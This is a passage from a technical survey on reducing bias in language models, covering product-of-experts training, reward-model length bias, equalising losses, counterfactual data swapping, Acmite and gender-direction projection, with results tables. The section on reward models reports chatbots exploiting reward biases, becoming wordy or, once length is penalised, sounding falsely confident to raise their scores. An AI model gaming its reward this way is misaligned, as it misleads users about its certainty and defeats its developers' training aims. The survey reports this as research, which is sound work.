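When accuracy rises on the misleading examples, it usually falls on the ordinary ones. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, repeated the HANS experiment with a product of experts. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to about 69%, while accuracy on the MNLI test set fell by 1.6 points.

They traced most of the lost accuracy on MNLI to the examples that the bias-only model could solve. The main model has a small gradient on these examples, so it learns little from them, as if the training set had shrunk. Putting the bias-only model back after training restored the accuracy on MNLI, but also the poor results on HANS.

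Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target. A teacher model, trained in the ordinary way, predicts a probability for each answer. The method raises these probabilities to the power 1 − β, where β is the bias-only model's probability for the right answer, and rescales them to sum to one. The main model learns to match the result. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the targets become 0.55 and 0.45 when β is 0.9, and 0.88 and 0.12 when β is 0.1. The main model still learns which answer is right, but gives it a lower probability when the shortcut alone would have been enough to find it. The method matched the product of experts on HANS without lowering accuracy on MNLI.

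The method worked less well where the shortcut applied to most of the data. One task is to spot duplicates among pairs of questions from the website Quora, and a model can solve almost 80% of the training examples from word overlap alone. Utama and colleagues tested the models on reworded pairs that share most of their words.

| Method | Accuracy on duplicates | Accuracy on non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
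| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% |

The product of experts made the model much better at rejecting false duplicates but much worse at recognising real ones. Discounting word overlap removes a shortcut, but it also removes real evidence that two questions are the same.

### Finding the bias without naming it

The methods so far require the developer to know the shortcut in order to model it. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), the same team instead trained a copy of the main model for several passes on a small random sample, for instance 2,000 examples. A model trained this way picks up surface patterns before it learns the task. Using this copy as the bias-only model in a product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly more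 than Clark and colleagues had achieved with a hand-built model of word overlap. But accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, a larger loss than theirs, probably because the sample-trained model captures several shortcuts and so discounts more examples. Gradually weakening the bias-only model during training recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered accuracy on HANS by 1.7 points.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the bias-only model instead of its data. It had 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model. To find out what the small model had learned, they examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. Most of these errors fit two known shortcuts, which the model had found without help. In 43% of the examples, it had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation.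 In another 43%, it had predicted an implication and the sentences shared many words.

These experiments concern quirks of datasets rather than social groups. BLIND, by Orgad and Belinkov (2022), applies the idea to gender and race. An auxiliary classifier called the success detector reads the main model's representation of an example and predicts whether the main model will get it right. The detector never sees the task labels. If it can still predict success, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the example probably contains a simple cue. The loss on each example is

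loss = −(1 − p_detector)^γ log p_main

where p_detector is the probability that the detector gives to what actually happened, success or failure. The detector's own loss does not affect the encoder.

The researchers tested BLIND for gender on the Bias in Bios biographies and for race on tweets with sentiment labels. They also tried a version in which the auxiliary classifier predicts the attribute itself, which does need gender or race labels. The table gives the results for BERT. The gap is again a root mean square in points. The correlation is between an occupation's gap and the share of women in it, so a high value means that errors follow the stereotype.

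| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Gender gap | Correlation | Tweets: accuracy | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 13.6 | 0.81 | 77.9% | 26.7 |
| BLIND | 82.6% | 13.7 | 0.69 | 76.1% | 24.0 |
| Classifier that predicts the attribute | 83.4% | 12.2 | 0.60 | 76.2% | 12.4 |
| Deleting gendered words and names | 86.3% | 12.3 | 0.70 | – | – |

BLIND did not reduce the gender gap with BERT, though it weakened the gap's link to the stereotype. With DeBERTa, another language model, the gap fell from 13.4 to 12.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Deleting the gendered words did about as well or better and barely reduced accuracy. On the tweets, BLIND removed about a tenth of the race gap, while the version that uses labels removed more than half.

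Part of the loss in accuracy comes from how Orgad and Belinkov chose their settings. Without gender labels, they could not measure the bias during development, so they used the strongest setting that kept 95% of the best accuracy.

The detector is also fairly crude. It was right on 85% of biographies and 76% of tweets, which is close to the main model's own accuracy, so a detector that always predicted success would have scored about the same. It gave less weight to 95% of the biographies that the main model classified correctly and only 33% of the others. BLIND therefore works largely by reducing the weight of easy examples, some of which are easy because of gender. Even so, gender and race became harder for a probe to extract from the representations as γ increased. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports the opposite for dataset shortcuts.

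### Length bias in reward models

Bias-only models have also been used in training chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. People often prefer the longer answer, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot becomes wordy.

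Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 560-million-parameter bias-only model together as a product of experts. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words without changing the length. They then used only the large model's scores to train the chatbot.

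Reinforcement learning made one chatbot's answers 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the debiased one. When human judges compared the two resulting chatbots, the chatbot trained with the debiased model scored 57%, counting a tie as half a win. Debiasing reduced but did not eliminate the correlation between length and score, which fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15 in the three reward models that Shen and colleagues tested.

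*ODIN* (2024) made the signal model explicit. Its reward model has two output layers on one shared network, a quality head and a length head, and training fits the sum of their scores to people's preferences. For a choice between two answers, adding scores multiplies the odds, so this too is a product of experts. A further loss separates the heads:

length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

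One loss term is lowest when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with length. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. The developer then discards the length head.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when people had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one, which is still below the 50% expected by chance. So the model was still not neutral between a long and a short answer to the same question, even with a correlation near zero. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason, which is that length corrections usually target a statistic pooled over many questions, whereas a reward model is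 used to compare answers to a single question.

### When length is a sign of quality

In the data that *ODIN* used, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would be only about four percentage points less accurate than the ordinary reward model. Some of this preference is a mistake, since padding can make an answer look thorough, but sometimes the longer answer is better. For a user who asks which stretches to do in the morning, several exercises with instructions are more useful than the name of one. In a summary, however, brevity is part of the task. As with gender words, whether length is a useful signal depends on the context.

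Fein and colleagues therefore required that length not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, rather than that scores ignore length. For each school mathematics problem, they collected a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

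All five tested reward models failed. The oldest favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Deleting a length direction from the models' representations narrowed the gaps in both cases (a later section covers this method). The same method worked much less well for flattery and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

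A length penalty can also lead a model to exploit a different bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot based on Llama-3.2-3B and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy did not change during training, so the penalty caused the change. Once extra length no longer raised the reward, the chatbot could still increase its score by sounding certain. This fits with a result from Fein and colleagues, whose reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer contained an expression of doubt.

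Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. This is because reinforcement learning produces new answers, and the remaining biases may matter only in those. Among 30 published works on bias in reward models and preference learning, they found none that reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the trained chatbot's answers, alongside correctness.

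Other surface features raise the same difficulty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question. A program can count all of these, so a signal model for each is easy to build, but counting may still miss much of what a reward model has learned wrongly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights preference pairs by how they affect the trained model, without singling out length. The correlation between these weights and the difference in length was −0.23, so length accounts for only about 5% of their variation. Reweighting by length alone still raised accuracy on the hard part of one reward-model test.

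### When the bias-only model is too capable

Everything so far depends on the bias-only model being bad at the task. If it instead predicted the right probability for every example, the combined prediction would fit the data best when the main model gave every answer the same probability, so the main model would learn nothing.

The nurse example can fail in the same way. A bias-only model that sees only the job cannot learn what "sister" means, but a small language model that reads the whole sentence would soon learn to give "she" a probability of 99% after "My sister is a nurse, and". Training would then push the main model towards giving "she" a probability of 50% instead of 92%, so it would lose the factual gender along with the stereotype.

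Sanh and colleagues observed this failure when they increased the size of the bias-only model. With a bias-only model of 4 million parameters, the main model scored 81% on MNLI, compared with 85% after ordinary training. With one of 41 million, it scored 28%, worse than guessing among three labels. On HANS it correctly classified 97% of the pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second, but only 3% of those in which it does. The larger bias-only model solved most of the training examples, so most of the remaining gradient came from its confident mistakes, which tend to be on examples where word overlap is misleading. The main model apparently learned the reverse shortcut, that sentences with many words in common do not imply each other.

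Adding some ordinary cross-entropy to the loss reduces the problem, because the main model then still learns from the examples that the bias-only model solves. With the 4-million-parameter model, this raised accuracy on MNLI from 81.4% to 83.3% but cut accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from 56% to 41%, which is still above the 27% reached with ordinary training.

A similar doubt applies to the first reward-model experiment. Shen and colleagues compared the two experts at equal sizes, where random guessing would be right half the time.

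| Size of each expert | Bias-only expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

A very small model can already count words, so a bias-only expert that had learned only length would probably not have gained ten points of accuracy as it grew. More probably, it was learning what makes an answer good, despite the noise in its input. Shen and colleagues paired the chatbot's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a bias-only expert of only 560 million parameters, which was probably too small to take over much of the task. A developer who scaled up the bias-only expert along with the main model would risk the failure that Sanh and colleagues found, although the main model's accuracy did not collapse in this comparison.

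Restricting the bias-only model's inputs is safer than restricting its size. Even a very large model cannot learn to interpret images if its only input is the question type, and a head trained to track length has little capacity to represent anything else. However, the developer must know what the unwanted signal is, a requirement that small models and success detectors were meant to remove.

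## Experiments that penalise gendered predictions in language models

A developer who can list the unwanted predictions word by word can use that list as the signal model, without an adversary or a bias-only model. Many gendered words in English come in pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". The list can consist of these pairs, and the penalty can act directly on the probabilities that the language model assigns to each word.

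### The equalising loss

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, added this penalty to the cross-entropy at every position in the training text:

penalty = (1/G) Σ |ln(p(female word) / p(male word))|

The sum runs over G = 223 word pairs. The nurse example in the first section used the same penalty with a single pair. The penalty compares words only within a pair, so the model can still learn whether a text is more likely to mention an actor or a member of Congress, of either gender.

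They trained an LSTM on about 8 million words and punctuation marks from the *Daily Mail* and measured bias in two ways. The first used templates such as "The doctor is a" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be "man" or "woman", and did the same for the other gendered pairs. The second counted how often neutral words appeared near male and near female words in text that the model generated. Both measures are average log ratios, ideally zero. They measured fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, for which lower is better.

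| Training | Perplexity | Bias in templates | Bias in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 117.8 | 1.447 | 0.531 |
| λ = 0.01 | 118.6 | 0.111 | 0.492 |
| λ = 0.1 | 118.7 | 0.013 | 0.459 |
| λ = 0.5 | 120.3 | 0.000 | 0.312 |
| λ = 1 | 121.0 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| λ = 2 | 123.2 | 0.000 | 0.221 |
| Gender-swapped data | 118.0 | 0.703 | 0.208 |
| Gender-swapped data, λ = 0.5 | 118.0 | 0.000 | 0.205 |

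The smallest penalty removed 92% of the bias in templates but only 7% of the bias in generated text, probably because of the form of the loss. If a model could set each prediction separately, the penalty would change a word's probability by at most λ/G, or 0.45 percentage points at λ = 1. That is enough to equalise two improbable words, and most of the 223 pairs are improbable after "The doctor is a". It makes little difference to "he" and "she" where one of them is very likely. Real networks share weights between predictions, so at high λ the effect on generated text was larger than this limit implies, but it still required a larger penalty than the effect on templates.

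At λ = 1 the perplexity rose by 2.7%, or 0.026 nats per word. This average covers every word, and most words have nothing to do with gender, so it could hide a large rise after phrases like "my sister", where the penalty is equally strong. Qian and colleagues proposed a penalty that takes account of context for future work. They also note that some gendered words, such as "pregnant", have no counterpart of the other gender to compare with.

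Bordia and Bowman's earlier *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) penalised the network when its vectors for neutral words pointed along a gender direction. The model became unstable above a certain penalty weight. When Qian and colleagues tried this method, it lowered the bias in generated text to 0.381 but raised the bias in templates to 1.861.

### Swapping gender words in the data

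The experiments in the last two rows of the table use counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the training text instead of the loss. A program copies the text, swaps the gendered words in the copy, and adds the copy to the original. In the nurse corpus, "she" and "he" would then each follow "nurse" half the time. "My sister is a nurse, and she" becomes "My brother is a nurse, and he", so the model still learns which pronoun goes with "sister". Unlike the equalising loss, swapping can therefore remove the stereotype without removing factual gender.

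The program can also weaken the signal by degrees. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that swaps words with some probability instead of adding a copy. If the program swaps a share r of the sentences in the nurse corpus, "she" follows "nurse" with probability 0.9 − 0.8r, which is 0.7 at r = 0.25.

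In the LSTM experiment, swapping reduced the bias in generated text about as much as the equalising loss at λ = 1, and barely raised perplexity. But it removed only about half of the bias in templates, even though men and women appeared in exactly the same contexts. One possible source of the remaining bias is the LSTM's initial word vectors, which came from other text. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

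Swapping is riskier when a developer uses it to retrain a finished model. It can produce sentences that people rarely write, such as "he is pregnant", and further training on unusual text can make a model less fluent. Parihar and colleagues therefore had a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences for which the smaller model's uncertainty about the meaning was highest. They measured this uncertainty by sampling several rephrasings, grouping those that implied one another, and checking how widely the probability was spread across the groups.

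| Model and training data | StereoSet (ideal 50) | Language score (ideal 100) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no retraining | 60.0 | 79.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT, swapped text | 58.6 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| BERT, swapped and rewritten | 57.8 | 78.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, no retraining | 63.2 | 77.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, swapped text | 57.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, swapped and rewritten | 56.1 | 75.3 | 50.8 |

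The language score is the share of StereoSet items in which a model prefers a meaningful sentence to nonsense. Plain swapping lowered BERT's score by 11.5 points, while rewriting lowered it by only 1.2. However, rewriting did not reduce the gender gap on Bias in Bios any more than plain swapping did, so its benefit was mostly in fluency.

### Combining several penalties

Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, apply the equalising loss only where the text seems to leave gender open, which they take to be any position after a stereotyped word such as "programmer" if no gendered word has appeared yet. This protects factual information about gender, provided that the text conveys it with a word on the method's list of gendered words.

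Their training data are about 14,000 pairs of news sentences, each consisting of an original and its gender-swapped copy. The total loss has four terms:

- ordinary cross-entropy on both sentences
- a neutralising loss, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped words after each version, for instance "he worked as a" and "she worked as a"
- the restricted equalising loss, which compares the two words in a pair with a 50/50 split
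- a sentence-level loss, which makes the two whole sentences equally likely.

The equalising terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. A developer could replace the 50/50 target with another split, such as 70/30, to weaken a stereotype without removing it. The original GPT-2 weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a prefix, a set of numbers that acts like ten extra words before the text.

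On StereoSet's sentence-completion items, the stereotype score fell from 62.6 to 55.7 and the language score only from 92.0 to 91.4. CrowS-Pairs fell from 56.9 to 51.5. When Wang and Demberg added the losses one at a time, swapped text alone lowered the stereotype score to 61.0 and the neutralising loss to 60.8. Most of the improvement came from the two equalising losses. (Unmodified GPT-2 had a language score of 77.5 in the work of Parihar and colleagues, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.)

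The method worked less well on Llama-2-7B. Its score on the completion items fell from 69.1 to 61.2, but on items that ask for a whole next sentence, its language score dropped from 94.7 to 79.2 on average. Some training runs scored close to chance.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.2 to 46.8 with GPT-2, although an untrained prefix caused the same increase. Wang and Demberg also read 100 sentences from the debiased model and found almost no occupational stereotypes, but 12 errors in gender reference, compared with 7 before debiasing. One error was "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign." Some women were still described through their husbands, a pattern that no pair of words captures. The model had also picked up the subject matter of its training data, and mentioned jobs in politics, academia and science 24 times instead of 11. The counts are small, but the errors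 suggest that the model lost some factual gender information despite the restriction.

A related penalty makes it easier to target signals other than gender. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present HEIMAT in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. The method has a language model generate sets of prompts that differ only in the social group they mention, then penalises differences between the predictions for these prompts. Training BERT this way on gender and race moved its CrowS-Pairs score, which is ideally 50, from 58.0 to 50.0 for gender and from 58.1 to 47.5 for race. The score for age, which the training did not target, worsened from 55.2 to 63.2.

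Such side effects are common. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four other debiasing methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias often increased another or made the model less coherent. HEIMAT also cannot distinguish harmful associations from useful knowledge, such as the fact that Christians are more likely than others to be found in churches, and its makers leave this problem open.

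### Acmite: penalising the effect of a stereotype

The same stereotype can be worded in many ways, so *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes the unwanted signal in whole sentences. Its signal model is a collection of 3,953 stereotypes, such as the claim that women lack technical competence. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to extract the stereotypes from two datasets and write a fair counterpart for each. The counterpart to this example says that women can have technical expertise and solve complex problems on their own.

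Training uses 3,704 neutral tasks. The model that needs debiasing first answers each task, and DeepSeek rewrites any answer that contains an unsupported assumption about gender. A similarity search then selects up to three stereotypes that are relevant to the task but not near-duplicates of each other. For every word of the answer, the model makes a prediction p₀ from the task alone, p_s with a stereotype added to the input, and p_f with the fair counterpart added. The loss, averaged over words and stereotypes, is

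total loss = −ln p₀(next word) + λ₁ KL(p_s ‖ p₀) + λ₂ KL(p_s ‖ p_f)

The first term, the anchor, keeps the model close to its own corrected answers. The second is based on the mutual information between the stereotype and the output, which equals the average KL divergence between predictions made with and without the stereotype. Lan and colleagues cannot compute this for whole answers, so they approximate it word by word. The third term pulls the stereotyped prediction towards the fair one. They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 1, then raise λ₁ in the last of four passes through the data.

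They don't use the mutual-information term alone because the neutral prediction it pulls towards can itself be biased. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 in a neutral sentence about a nurse, 0.95 with the stereotype added and 0.6 with the fair counterpart. The mutual-information term is 0.09, and it falls to zero once the stereotyped prediction drops to 0.8. The third term is 0.09 at that point, so it keeps pulling the prediction towards 0.6. With both weights at 1, the two terms balance when the prediction is about 0.71.

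Neither KL term changes the neutral prediction directly, because training treats p₀ and p_f as fixed targets. Users will normally see the neutral prediction, since they won't add a stereotype to their question. It changes only through the anchor and through the trained weights that all three predictions share. This indirect influence may help explain why the measured effects are modest.

These weights form an adapter, a small add-on to the unchanged model. Acmite switches it on only when the input is similar enough to one of the collected stereotypes. With Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the adapter switched on for about 1% of the questions in two general tests of science and mathematics and 9% in a test of physical common sense. Leaving it on for every input lowered scores on these tests by 3 to 8 points compared with the original model. Switching it off for unrelated inputs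 removed almost all of this loss, so the switch protects general ability more than the training does.

### How Acmite compares with other methods

Lan and colleagues compared Acmite with five other methods on Phi-4-mini. BiasDPO and GenderAlign train a model to prefer unbiased answers to biased ones, and SynDebias trains it on synthetic examples. BiasEdit changes selected weights, and DSO adjusts the network's internal activity. The BBQ columns separate ambiguous questions from those whose text states the answer.

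| Method | BBQ ambiguous: accuracy | BBQ ambiguous: bias | BBQ stated: accuracy | BBQ stated: bias | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.37 | −1.59 | 89.42 | 1.18 | 59.06 | 67.45 | 93.92 |
| BiasDPO | 95.66 | −1.09 | 86.85 | 1.45 | 59.38 | 65.97 | 93.46 |
| SynDebias | 87.09 | −2.54 | 89.25 | 1.34 | 59.38 | 68.32 | 94.24 |
| GenderAlign | 87.17 | −0.49 | 62.13 | 0.77 | 60.62 | 67.02 | 91.62 |
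| BiasEdit | 67.00 | −0.92 | 74.40 | 0.68 | 53.25 | 71.20 | 74.61 |
| DSO | 90.09 | −1.52 | 89.85 | 0.73 | 60.00 | 66.49 | 93.46 |
| Acmite | 89.54 | −0.46 | 90.09 | 0.58 | 55.63 | 64.39 | 93.46 |

Acmite has the best overall balance, but it removes only part of the bias, closing 38% of the distance to the ideal score on CrowS-Pairs and 18% on StereoSet. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs; if so, the improvement is 11 pairs.

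The error rate on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 7.6% to 10.5%, meaning the model more often named a person when it should have answered "unknown". However, its wrong answers were split more evenly between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped ones. The bias score had been close to zero from the start.

When Lan and colleagues left out the mutual-information term, the StereoSet score was 67.05, almost unchanged from the original model, while CrowS-Pairs improved slightly more than with the full method. Without the fair-reference term, the StereoSet score was 64.92 and the CrowS-Pairs score was the same 55.63. The mutual-information term accounted for most of the StereoSet improvement, and the fair reference helped mainly with BBQ bias. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell only when both terms were present.

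With GenderAlign, the bias on stated questions fell to 0.77, but the model answered more than a third of them incorrectly. The original experiments in *GenderAlign* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) did not reveal this problem because the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model they used had little accuracy to lose. Its BBQ accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.7%, still below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The model may also learn more than fairness from the training data, since human evaluators preferred every "chosen" answer to its "rejected" counterpart but found gender bias in only half of the rejected ones.

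*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) penalises any difference in probability between a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and keeps the probability of a nonsense sentence unchanged. A model can satisfy both conditions by making the two meaningful sentences equally unlikely, and the nonsense sentence may then be more likely than either. Xu, Xu and colleagues lowered the StereoSet gender score of Llama-3-8B from 72.3 to 49.2, but the language score fell by 13.4 points. On Phi-4-mini the language score fell by 19.3 points and the stereotype score got worse. Lan and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, so some of those methods might do better with more tuning.

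Acmite's effect varied between models:

| Measure | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 59.06 → 55.63 | 57.50 → 56.25 | 63.44 → 59.38 |
| StereoSet | 67.45 → 64.39 | 67.54 → 67.02 | 70.68 → 68.06 |
| BBQ ambiguous: accuracy | 92.37 → 89.54 | 91.54 → 91.68 | 75.00 → 77.01 |
| BBQ stated: accuracy | 89.42 → 90.09 | 86.57 → 86.78 | 81.21 → 82.55 |
| School mathematics | 80.89 → 81.20 | 79.61 → 79.53 | 84.15 → 80.94 |
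| Average of three general tests | 73.10 → 73.24 | 68.21 → 68.08 | 75.54 → 74.29 |

The StereoSet score barely changed with Qwen. With Llama, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.2 points, which is hard to explain. The switch depends only on the question, so it should have turned on the adapter for about 1% of the problems with every model. That is too few to cause such a fall, so some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

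On the same tests, GenderAlign reduced Llama's accuracy on stated BBQ questions from 81.2% to 39.3%, but Qwen's only from 86.6% to 85.1%. A method's side effects on one model therefore don't reliably predict its side effects on another.

### From matched sentences to ordinary use

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet can show that a model's preferences between closely matched sentences have shifted, but they do not measure a general level of gender bias. For example, before debiasing, Qwen had an almost perfect bias score of 0.14 on ambiguous BBQ questions but a StereoSet score of 67.5.

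Even the two sentence tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, often disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) compared gender scores on both tests for several models, some of them debiased, and found a rank correlation of 0.33, which was not statistically significant. StereoSet's gender items mostly concern personality, while those in CrowS-Pairs mostly concern behaviour. Some items don't test gender at all, such as one that contrasts a young grandfather with an old one. After Zakizadeh and Pilehvar repaired the items and balanced the types of stereotype, the correlation rose to 0.67.

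Another question is whether any of these scores predict how a model behaves when people use it. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English, each about a person with a given job. They scored the gender of the characters in three ways and compared the results with three short tests of gender and occupation, including one adapted from WinoBias.

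Among three sizes of Llama-2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three short tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of writing task and score. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three, on average. Results also varied between writing tasks, so a good result for stories did not imply a good result for language exercises. The models are old and the study covers only jobs and two genders, but it is direct evidence that a better benchmark score does not mean less bias everywhere.

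Lan and colleagues give four examples of open writing. In one, the models continued a scene in which a new CEO and an executive assistant enter a boardroom. The original model made the CEO a man and the assistant a woman, while the model with Acmite left both genders unstated. All four examples favour Acmite, but they are selected cases and do not show how often it succeeds. Even consistent success in open writing would not establish that the association is gone, since Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, detected such associations inside models whose outputs showed no bias.

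## Experiments that delete a gender direction inside the model

A developer can also edit a model's representations directly. Models often store gender along a direction, so that moving a representation one way makes it more female and the other way more male. That direction serves as the signal model. Deleting it takes one line of arithmetic and, in the simplest version, no retraining.

### Gender as a direction

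The method began with word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector (a list of, say, 300 numbers) and place words with similar uses close together. Differences between vectors often carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in an embedding trained on Google News, "man" minus "woman" also roughly equals "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

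To find the gender direction, they subtracted the vectors in ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They then computed the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among these differences. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the gender component of a word w is the dot product w·v, and projection removes it:

w′ = w − (w·v)v

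Suppose the model represents each word with only two numbers, with "she" at (0.3, 0.4), "he" at (−0.3, −0.4) and "nurse" at (1.1, −0.2). "She" minus "he" is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so the gender direction v is (0.6, 0.8). The gender component of "nurse" is 1.1 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5v moves the word to (0.8, −0.6). This changes its distance from "she" from 1.00 to 1.12 and its distance from "he" from 1.41 to 1.12, so it is now equally far from both. A developer who wanted to weaken the association without removing it could subtract half the component, which would put "nurse" at (0.95, −0.4).

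Bolukbasi and colleagues kept the gender component of gender-specific words like "sister". They picked out 218 such words using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million terms. The classifier's F1 score in cross-validation was 0.63, so the method probably neutralises some gender-specific words and misses some words that it should neutralise. They also moved pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both. This step erases the sense of "grandfather" that means exempting something old, such as a building, from a new law.

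They then generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and showed each to ten crowd-workers. The share of analogies in which most workers saw a stereotype fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% after. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

They also offered a soft version, which follows the general recipe of a main loss plus a weighted penalty. It looks for a linear transformation T of all the vectors that minimises

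‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where W contains all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term keeps the dot products between words as they were, and the second penalises any gender component in the neutral words. With λ = 0.2, the soft version removed less bias than full projection and preserved the embedding's quality no better.

### Weakening the component by degrees

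Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, dropped the list of exempt words and projected the whole vocabulary. They also tried partial projection, which keeps a fraction f of each word's gender component. The fraction depends on η, the length of what remains of the vector once the gender component is gone. One of their three formulas is

f = 1/(η + 1)²

so a word with η = 1 keeps 25% of its gender component and a word with η = 5 keeps 3%. Words that mean little apart from gender therefore keep the most. (Dev and Phillips describe the aim the other way round, as sparing words that lie far from the gender axis, but their formulas do the opposite.)

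The table compares these methods on a Wikipedia embedding. The ranking test orders professions by similarity to male words and again by similarity to female words, then correlates the two orders. WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, measures how much more closely male words are associated with careers, and female words with family, than the reverse.

| Method | Ranking (ideal 1) | WEAT (ideal 0) | Accuracy on neutral analogies |
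|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 1.623 | 62.3% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.917 | 1.221 | 56.1% |
| Full projection | 0.996 | 1.233 | 56.5% |
| Partial projection | 0.994 | 1.253 | 57.1% |
| Randomly swapping half the gendered words in the text | 0.983 | 1.164 | 56.5% |

Partial projection had almost the same effect as full projection, probably because most word vectors have a large η, so the formula leaves very little of the gender component. Full projection nearly perfected the ranking but lowered the WEAT score by only a quarter. The drop may be small partly because WEAT divides by the spread of the associations, so the score can stay high even when all of them shrink.

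Dev and Phillips also found a gender direction without any word pairs, by subtracting the average of ten common male names from the average of ten common female names. This direction was similar to the usual one, with a dot product of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical. Names make it possible to model signals that have no equivalent of "he" and "she". Dev and Phillips used half of the names to find a direction and the other half to test how strongly each group's names were associated with pleasant or unpleasant words. Projection reduced the WEAT score from 1.80 to 0.43 for African-American and European-American names, and from 1.46 to 0.48 for Hispanic and European-American names. For names typical of older and younger people, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.70.

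### What Gonen and Goldberg found after debiasing

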